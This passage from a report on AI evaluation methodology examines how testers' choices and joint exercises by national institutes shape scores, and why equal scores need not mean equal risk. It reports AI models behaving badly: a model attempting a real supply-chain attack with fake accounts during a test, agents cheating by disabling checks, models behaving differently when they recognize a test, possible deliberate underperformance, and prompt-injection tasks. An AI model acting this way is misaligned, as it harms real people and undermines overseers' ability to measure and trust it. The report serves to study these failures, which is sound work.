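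McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting a problem as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Using ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who fixes the total budget still has to decide how to divide it among attempts, and that decision favours some models over others.

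### What developers disclose

Developers' reports differ so much that readers often can't tell how hard the developer tried. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers had disclosed about their evaluations of one model each. It judged these disclosures against the EU code of practice, which calls for state-of-the-art elicitation.

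| Developer and model | Elicitation described |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, tools and scaffolds; prompts revised after failures; versions without refusals for tests on weapons of mass destruction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts per task in cyber tests; tools; further training, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds and tools; 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; varied prompts |
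| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

The five developers in the lower rows may have done more than they disclosed, and all eight have since released newer models. But a regulator using these documents could not have compared dangerous-capability scores across all eight.

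Even the three more open developers are hard to compare. A model with a 5% chance of solving a cyber task on each independent attempt has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 46% in 12 and 92% in 50, so the range Google reported covers very different tests. OpenAI did not specify which evaluations used further training or special scaffolds. For tests of AI research skills, Google reported either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, but a task that needs an hour of uninterrupted work is possible only in the longer runs.

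### Ways to make effort comparable

The simplest proposal is to give every model the same fixed budget. This keeps costs predictable and lets testers add new models to an old ranking. AISI has used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to track progress. However, someone has to choose the budget, and the choice affects the size of the gaps between models, the apparent pace of progress and sometimes the ranking. McFadyen and colleagues recommend matched budgets for comparing generations of models, but over a large shared range rather than at a single value.

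A fixed budget can also be hard to keep. ARC Prize's policy is to spend no more than $10,000 on a run, but the twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra it published cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each. Giving models the same reasoning setting doesn't equalize spending either. With the standard scaffold, ARC Prize paid about $38,000 for Astra's run at low effort but only $26,000 for its far more successful run at maximum effort. The model probably needed fewer tokens overall at maximum effort because it learned how the games worked sooner.

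AISI and McFadyen and colleagues prefer a curve that plots the score against the budget. For the two invented models, a curve would reveal both A's early lead and B's later one. It need not cost more than a single test at the largest budget, because testers can note when each success occurred and read off the scores for smaller budgets. (A model that knew it had fewer tokens might have worked differently, so these readings are approximate.)

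The slope at the end indicates whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it as

slope = (score at full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives the gain in points for each tenfold increase. If a model scores 60% with 10 million tokens and 59.4% with 5 million, the slope is 0.6 / 0.301, or about 2 points. Their cut-off for a levelling curve is 1 point, so this one is still rising and the 60% is only a lower bound. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" along similar lines, which would tell testers how much they must spend before a low score means anything.

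A flat curve does not prove that a model has reached its ceiling, because the curve varies only the budget. Another scaffold might make the curve rise again or raise all of it, as the provider adapter did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. If two models' curves cross, the curves alone do not show which model is more capable. Whoever applies a legal threshold still has to choose a point on the curve.

The danger that worries the authority could determine how much elicitation effort a test uses. A tester would declare what kind of attacker the test imitates, such as a lone amateur with $100 or a criminal group with specialists and $1 million, and match the elicitation to that attacker. AISI's protocol distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. OpenAI's safety framework has a similar rule, under which the resources for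 elicitation should reflect those of the attackers in each threat scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such documents, gave OpenAI 75% on this criterion. It criticized the company for not specifying what resources it assumes attackers have or how much computation it spends on further training.

Even a precisely declared level of effort may be the wrong one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* says that the tester stands in for the real attacker, so the result puts an upper bound on the risk only if the tester is at least as dangerous. A few evaluation engineers with a week may not match a criminal group with a year. The declared level also goes out of date, because $100 buys more tokens every year. And if two countries worry about different attackers, their scores will measure different risks.

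*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulation require developers to state and defend the assumption that their elicitation was adequate, along with the other assumptions behind their evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart concede that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. METR's guidelines suggest a way to test the assumption about elicitation. Testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and a second team then tries to make such an improvement. If the second team succeeds, the first team's effort was too low.

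This comes closest to what bank supervisors do when they inspect a bank's model, but the second team needs enough time and access to make a serious attempt. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If outside testers can use only the public version of a model, its safeguards may also block answers that would reveal a dangerous ability, and request limits may keep them from running enough attempts. If such a team fails to beat the developer's score, its failure is weak evidence that the developer tried hard enough.

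## What joint tests by governments and developers have shown

Measuring how far AI testers disagree requires several of them to test the same model, much as the Basel Committee had 32 banks rate the same borrowers. Governments and developers have run joint tests since 2024, but most had another aim, such as agreeing on a method or covering more languages. In two cases, government institutes published side-by-side scores for the same model on the same tasks, and some of the scores were far apart in both.

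### Three institutes and one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's pilot exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public benchmarks that were already too easy for it, because they wanted to study the process and not the model. The teams met every week, wrote down their settings and used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

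| Institute | GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension (F1) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (first result 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples. The first scores still differed by more than 5 points. After sharing code and reading the model's answers together, the teams traced the gap to two differences in their test programs. The programs extracted the final answer in different ways and allowed different numbers of tokens for the reasoning. Once the teams removed these differences,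 the scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

That agreement is weaker evidence of reproducibility than it looks, because the teams reached it by comparing results. A team that looks for errors when its score differs from the others will find the errors that caused the difference, but it may miss errors that all the teams share.

The gap of more than 9 points on SQuAD2.0 came from deliberate differences in prompting. The institutes followed the same broad strategy but wrote their own prompts to see how much this affected scores, and the American team spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark. Debugging could not close the gap because nobody had made a mistake. The Network's remedy was to report the range of scores across prompting strategies.

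### Ten languages, tested mostly in Singapore

For the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules). A third model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages graded them again.

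Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different systems for running the models. Comparing their scores with Singapore's could have been a small test of reproducibility, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) doesn't include that comparison in its main findings. In the same exercise, the model grader and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages.

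The Japanese institute's detailed counts show what this does to a comparison of two models. Each model answered the same 400 prompts:

| Share of answers judged acceptable | Model 1 (%) | Model 2 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as grader | 89.8 | 97.3 | 7.5 |
| Human graders | 79.8 | 92.5 | 12.8 |

The grading model never rejected an answer that people accepted, but it accepted about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and almost two thirds of Model 2's. A typical mistake was accepting an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. Because the grader missed a larger number of Model 1's bad answers, it made the two models look more alike than they were.

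The human grades were not fully independent either, because the Japanese annotators could see the grading model's verdicts while they worked. The institute recommended hiding them in future. Graders in different countries also applied different standards. In one case, the model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader considered the answer detailed enough to be usable.

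Translation changed some of the tasks. The English word "forge", in a prompt about handwriting, became a Malay word meaning "copy", which made the request sound less suspicious. The Canadian institute pointed out that a request for a T. S. Eliot poem, meant to test respect for copyright, was harmless under Canadian law because the copyright had expired there. Scores in two languages can therefore differ even if the model, settings and grader are the same.

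*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines African participation in AI testing, also criticises the division of labour, classifying the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. A country in that position can check only the grading behind a score.

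In a separate part of the exercise, Britain tested Mistral Large on cyber tasks. This time the members agreed on the prompts and used Inspect from the start. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time and made the review of the answers more thorough. It also meant the exercise could not show how much the members would have disagreed otherwise.

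### Agents in nine languages and on two cyber benchmarks

The third exercise moved on to testing agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the exercise's results to July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* stresses that the aim was to understand methodological problems and that the scores were secondary.

One part dealt with data leaks and fraud. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which Singapore again ran for everyone. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests, but a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the agent could carelessly leak a password. Model A behaved safely in 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B in 14% to 35%. Each score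 comes from a single run, and with 156 tasks the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

Grading agents was harder than grading conversations. On average, one grading model disagreed with people on about 23% of the tasks and the other on about 28%. People also struggled to agree on some cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The institutes also reported different figures for the same test. For Model A in English, the Canadian chapter gives an overall pass rate of 57.1% and the French chapter gives 60%, possibly because the institutes treated ungradable cases differently. Leaving these cases out of the total raises the rate.

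The translators now had to deal with code as well as text. If they translated a name in the task but not in the agent's tool, the tool could fail. The Canadian institute saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi than in English. It suspects that hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi because the models were worse at carrying them out, not because the models were more careful.

In the cyber part, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 of InterCode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7, and each institute then varied different settings. Because several institutes tested the same models on the same tasks, the exercise came close to measuring how much testers disagree, but the analysis pooled their results. The best-fitting statistical model includes the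 benchmark, the AI model, the token limit, the tools, the prompt and the temperature, but not the institute that ran the test, so it can't show whether British, European and Australian scores differed.

In the joint test of these two models, the choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, partly because the agents found ways around a missing tool, such as running Python from the command line. Doubling the token limit to 5 million hardly helped, although AISI's later work with stronger models found large gains from bigger budgets. In the detailed results, higher temperatures lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's. The recommendations at the end swap the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the swap.

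Reading the agents' logs also revealed faults in the test. The instructions for one InterCode task referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any institute that uses this version of the benchmark has the same error in its test.

### Singapore and Korea build two pipelines

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), on the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, mentions new guidance for testers but no fourth joint exercise. A newer test by two of the members comes closest to showing what a regulator would want to know. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe how the Singaporean and Korean institutes each built their own system for testing agents and then ran the same scenarios on both.

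The scenarios were ordinary office tasks with no attacker. In one, the agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes also mention that the agent's own company is considering suing the other company. The agent has to remind its colleagues of this without telling the outsiders.

Each institute wrote six scenarios, and both ran all twelve, ten times for each of three models. They used the same marking criteria and the same fourth model as grader and as simulated user. Almost everything else could differ. Singapore let the agent talk to the simulated user directly, while Korea made the user a tool that the agent had to call. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. Some of Korea's tools were connected to live services, where Singapore used imitations. The table shows the share of runs that met every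 criterion for correctness and the share that met every criterion for safety:

| Scenarios and model | Correct, Singapore's system (%) | Correct, Korea's system (%) | Safe, Singapore's system (%) | Safe, Korea's system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's, A | 38.3 | 41.7 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Singapore's, B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Singapore's, C | 50.0 | 43.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| Korea's, A | 71.4 | 70.0 | 46.4 | 40.0 |
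| Korea's, B | 74.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 52.9 |
| Korea's, C | 65.4 | 50.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 |

On safety, the two systems' scores never differ by more than 7.5 points, a difference that chance could explain with about 60 runs each, and model B ranks first on both. On correctness in Singapore's scenarios, model B is the best of the three on Singapore's system and the worst on Korea's, and its two scores differ by 23 points. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred comparisons, although this is the largest of six gaps, which makes it weaker evidence of a real difference.

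Part of the disagreement on Korea's scenarios comes from how Singapore treated runs that reached the step limit. Singapore excluded 17 such runs, while no run on Korea's system reached its limit. Counting those runs as failures would have lowered Singapore's score for model C from 65.4% to 56.7% and narrowed the gap with Korea's result from 15 points to 7. For model B, the gap would have narrowed from 8 points to less than 2.

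Similar safety scores can also come from different behaviour. An agent can't leak anything in an email it never sends, so the institutes excluded safety criteria that a run had not tested. For model C in Korea's scenarios, the excluded criteria made up 19% of the safety criteria on Korea's system but only 2.5% on Singapore's. The two safety scores, 36.5% and 38.0%, are therefore close but rest partly on different evidence.

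People checked about a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grader on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Because a run must meet every criterion, a single grading error can change its result, and agreement on whole runs in Singapore's sample was lower, at 91.7%. Both institutes used the same grader, so any mistakes it made on both systems would not show up as disagreement between the institutes. With separate graders, the scores might have been further apart.

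### Pre-release tests and tests by rivals

In the best-known joint tests of commercial models, the American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before their release. The institutes looked at similar dangers, including cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, but each chose its own tasks and methods. On the American institute's 40 public cyber challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the test. The British institute used a different set that included private challenges. A difference between the two institutes' percentages could come from the tasks, the setup or both, so these tests don't provide an estimate of how well the testers agree.

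OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for traits such as flattery, sabotage and willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, invented facts and scheming. In the test for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's own reasoning models declined less often and gave more wrong answers.

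The companies relaxed some of their safeguards for each other, which an outside tester can't count on. But OpenAI warned against reading the results as exact comparisons, partly because each company knows its own models much better, which is another example of unequal elicitation effort. To measure how much their results disagreed, both companies would have had to run the same test on the same model.

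Unlike joint tests, CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models use one tester for many models. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared three DeepSeek models with several American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Differences between testers can't explain that gap, because CAISI tested all the models itself.

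The result may not extend to every service that uses DeepSeek's models, because CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own servers, and a company offering the same models to customers could add its own filters. CAISI is also part of the US government, which is competing with China, and it chose the benchmarks, the jailbreak and the models. This raises a concern about bias that a careful procedure doesn't remove. An institute in a third country could address it by repeating the test with its own setup, and wouldn't need DeepSeek's permission because the models are open.

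### What an interlaboratory comparison requires

Chemists face the same problem when several laboratories measure the lead in drinking water. Their solution is an interlaboratory comparison, for which the international standard ISO 5725 provides the statistics. An organizer divides one sample among the laboratories, and each measures its portion several times without seeing the others' results. The organizer then publishes the spread within laboratories and the spread between them. The two add up as variances:

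reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance.

The Singaporean and Korean scores allow a rough version of this calculation. For two laboratories, half the squared difference between their results estimates the reproducibility variance. The average over the six pairs of correctness scores is 75, equivalent to a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Chance variation between runs accounts for at most about 39 of the 75. The remaining 36 or so corresponds to a standard deviation of 6 points between the institutes, which more runs would not reduce. But the 23-point gap for model B accounts for 60% of the total, so a different choice of models could have produced a very different figure.

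Almost all of the variation in the pilot's scores was between institutes. The three SQuAD2.0 scores had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, while the two institutes that reported their own uncertainty put it at 0.3 and 0.4. A regulator who saw only one institute's score and error bar would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

Two or three institutes are too few to estimate the reproducibility standard deviation reliably. If two institutes test one model, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to 32 times the estimate, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 times for ten institutes. The Network has ten members, so it could run a ten-institute comparison if all of them took part.

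Each institute would need exactly the same model. If the model is open, they can all download the same file, but the developer of a closed model would have to freeze a version and give every institute the same access to it. The institutes would also have to submit their scores before seeing anyone else's, and keep those first scores in the published results even if they later found a bug. The pilot kept Singapore's first score of 89.9% in its published results, which is the only reason outsiders know how large the bug's effect was.

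The organizer must also decide how much of the procedure to prescribe. If all institutes follow the same written instructions, the spread in their scores shows whether the instructions are clear and complete enough. Letting each institute use its normal methods shows how much a score depends on who produced it. An authority that receives scores from several countries needs this second comparison as long as the countries have no common procedure.

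In a chemical comparison, the organizer can also add a known amount of lead to the water and see which laboratories find it. The nearest equivalent for AI is the password-locked model that METR suggested for checking elicitation. The organizer would send every institute the model but not the password, then measure how much of the hidden ability each one brought out.

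## Validity: whether equal scores mean equal risk

Premise 4 of the argument is that models with equal scores pose equal risk. This is false for the tests in common use, even when testers agree closely on the scores. A score measures only the beginning of a chain of events that ends in harm, and both models and developers can change a score without changing the risk.

### From biology questions to a weapon

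Developers often use biology questions to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Several things have to be true before a high score means a high risk:

1. The model knows the biology, and not just the answers to these questions.
2. A person without training can get that knowledge out of the model and notice when it is wrong.
3. That person can do the practical work in a laboratory.
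4. The product works as a weapon, and nobody stops its maker from using it.

The score is direct evidence only for the first step. Two models with the same score can differ at the second step, for instance if one developer blocks dangerous questions and the other releases a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the second and third steps on 153 people with little laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet but no AI models, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Both groups worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

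Models of that generation outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet they made little difference in the laboratory. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but chance could explain that gap. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

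### What a refusal rate leaves out

The refusal rate on a fixed list of harmful requests measures risk only indirectly. For a higher rate to mean less harm, the list must resemble what attackers ask for, in substance and in wording. A model that refuses in a short chat must also refuse during long tasks in which it uses tools. And the help it withholds must be hard to get elsewhere.

The average also doesn't show which requests the model fulfilled. If models A and B each refuse 98 of 100 requests, A may have written two insults and B two sets of instructions for a weapon. The refusal rate counts every request equally, as a bank's leverage ratio does with assets. Testers could instead weight requests by severity, as a bank's capital ratio weights assets by risk, but they have no record of past losses from which to estimate the weights.

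An incident in July 2026 showed that a model's actions can differ greatly from its answers. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had real internet access, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model tried a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others use. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of AISI's 43 runs.

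Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

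A question-based test would have given Mythos 5 a good score in this situation. Five other models also often attacked after stating that attacking would harm real people, though for some of them the gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

### Test questions in the training data

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training can answer some of them from memory. If two models can each solve 60% of the problems unaided, but one has memorized the answers to half the problems, that model scores 80% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6).

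*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests whether a model has memorized a benchmark by giving it a few of the benchmark's examples and checking whether it continues with other questions from the same test. The method was tried on 20 benchmarks with four base models (models that have not yet had their final training). Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval together with their solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the figures were 85% and zero. The paper also cites audits of a coding agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements nobody had given it, while its predecessor never did so.

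Exposure to test questions during training can distort a model's apparent risk in either direction, depending on the kind of test. Memorized biology answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that has learned to refuse the exact requests on a published list looks safer than it is, because an attacker can make requests that aren't on the list. Keeping the questions secret reduces both problems but, as Manheim notes, makes the method less transparent.

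### High scores by a shortcut

Some agent benchmarks give passing scores to agents that can't do the task. τ-bench includes requests that a good agent should turn down, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did. They say a valid result requires both task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task only if it has the ability in question, and outcome validity, which means that the grader passes only real solutions. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

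Capable agents also find shortcuts by themselves. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They searched the American institute's old test logs and found two types of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds an existing solution, for example by searching the web for a walkthrough. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

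| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs with a success due to cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2 |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | 4.8 |

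These shares are lower bounds. On the first two benchmarks they are smaller than the usual variation between runs, so cheating would rarely have changed a comparison, though it could have on CVE-Bench.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Asking the models about their cheating doesn't solve the problem, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its results.

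When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the score depended on how METR treated cheating. The time horizon here is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
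|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Its usual scoring rule also lowers a model's capability score for breaking the rules to get at the answers, although a readiness to break rules is itself a reason for concern about risk.

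### Models that recognize a test

After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cyber challenges to find out how often different models would attack outsiders. They also read the models' reasoning to see why a model had stopped short of an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code (%) | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
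| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows are a counterexample to premise 4. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack where an attack looks easier.

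The low rates of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret because these models suspect tests more often. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. Its successors considered this much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

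Two models with equal scores can pose different risks if one of them behaves better when it recognizes a test. In an invented example, model A recognizes 80% of test scenarios as tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the rest, so its measured attack rate is 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. Model B never recognizes a test and attacks in 2% of all scenarios, so it gets the same score. In real use, where A has no test to recognize, it would attack in 10% of scenarios, five times as often as B.

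Recognizing a test can also make a model appear more dangerous than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated. The model may have attacked more freely because it treated the scenario as having no real victims, in which case the 32% figure overstates the danger.

Models' awareness of being tested appears to be increasing. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to estimate how often this awareness affects its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, reports signs of this awareness in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post argues that Anthropic publishes almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't correct for it.

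Capability tests are less affected by whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that an agent that completes a task has shown it can do the task, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A failure is more ambiguous, because a model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately underperform. This is another reason to treat a capability score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

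### Which results the public sees

A developer that runs ten safety tests and publishes only the eight its model passed may report every figure truthfully. Its report will look the same as one from a developer that ran only eight tests and whose model passed them all.

Developers also influence which outside results exist. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported in September that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time, although AISI later included the model in its 100 scenarios. Two weeks later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that AISI would reportedly not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A missing result is not evidence that a model is dangerous, but it leaves an authority without an outside result to compare.

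Outside testers who get access may have to accept conditions. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, and METR understood it as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public material, and METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

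### Where the likeness to banks ends

A bank benefits from a lenient risk model, just as an AI developer benefits from choosing tests on which its model looks good. A bank can also buy assets whose risk weights understate their real risk. This gives it a higher capital ratio for the same real risk, much as training for a known benchmark raises a model's score.

AI evaluation scores are harder to validate than banks' estimates of loan risk. An AI model may act differently because someone is testing it. A bank's estimate can affect a loan, since charging a risky borrower more interest may make default more likely, but inspecting a loan doesn't temporarily make it safer. A supervisor who distrusts a bank's estimates can also wait and compare them with actual defaults, as the Basel Committee has done. For the worst harms from AI, there is no record of past cases to check a score against, and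 regulators would not want to wait for one to accumulate.

### Uplift studies and open-world evaluations

One of the two main proposals from researchers for measuring risk more directly is the human uplift study, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which measures how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. These studies test things that a benchmark leaves out, including whether a novice can ask the right questions and use the answers. NIST has drafted guidance on them.

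The trial's 128 regular participants together spent at least 18,000 hours in a laboratory, and the result is still imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to a quarter or more than doubled it. Detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 640 people, four times as many as took part. The trial would also be hard to repeat, because developers have since replaced the mid-2025 models it used.

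The trial also could not rank models. Participants could switch between three developers' products, so the trial measured only what AI in general added. A regulator who wanted to compare three models would need a separate group of participants for each.

Cheaper uplift studies lose some validity. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked only on computers, with 10 people on the written tasks and 47 on the programming tasks. Most tasks came from existing benchmarks, so the study could measure whether AI helps people answer the questions but not whether they could do the laboratory work.

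The other proposal is the open-world evaluation, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as a close study of a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings. People may step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, and the main result is a careful reading of the logs rather than a score.

In their first such evaluation, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded after ten days and about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. The agent needed avoidable help once, when it lost track of its login details. The logs also showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which a pass-or-fail grader would have missed.

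Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that another team may be unable to repeat a run exactly, that the internet changes between runs, and that such evaluations "cannot cleanly rank models". Telling an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time would take about 59 runs of each. At $1,000 a run, this would cost almost $120,000, and it would mean submitting 118 breathing-exercise apps to Apple for review. A benchmark run can also be expensive, as ARC Prize's bills show, but it produces results on many tasks.

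An evaluation that is easier to reproduce can be a less valid measure of risk. GPQA Diamond has short questions, fixed answers and no contact with the outside world, which help different teams get the same score but also make it unlike any real attack. A trial in a working laboratory is closer to a real attack, but its results would be harder to reproduce because each new team would bring different participants, equipment and models.

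### Ranking models and warning early

Defenders of evaluation scores can accept all this and still argue that the scores are useful. Manheim argues that evaluations give policymakers imperfect information, but far better information than they would otherwise have. On this view, an authority could use scores to rank models or as an early warning, even if it can't determine a model's level of risk from them.

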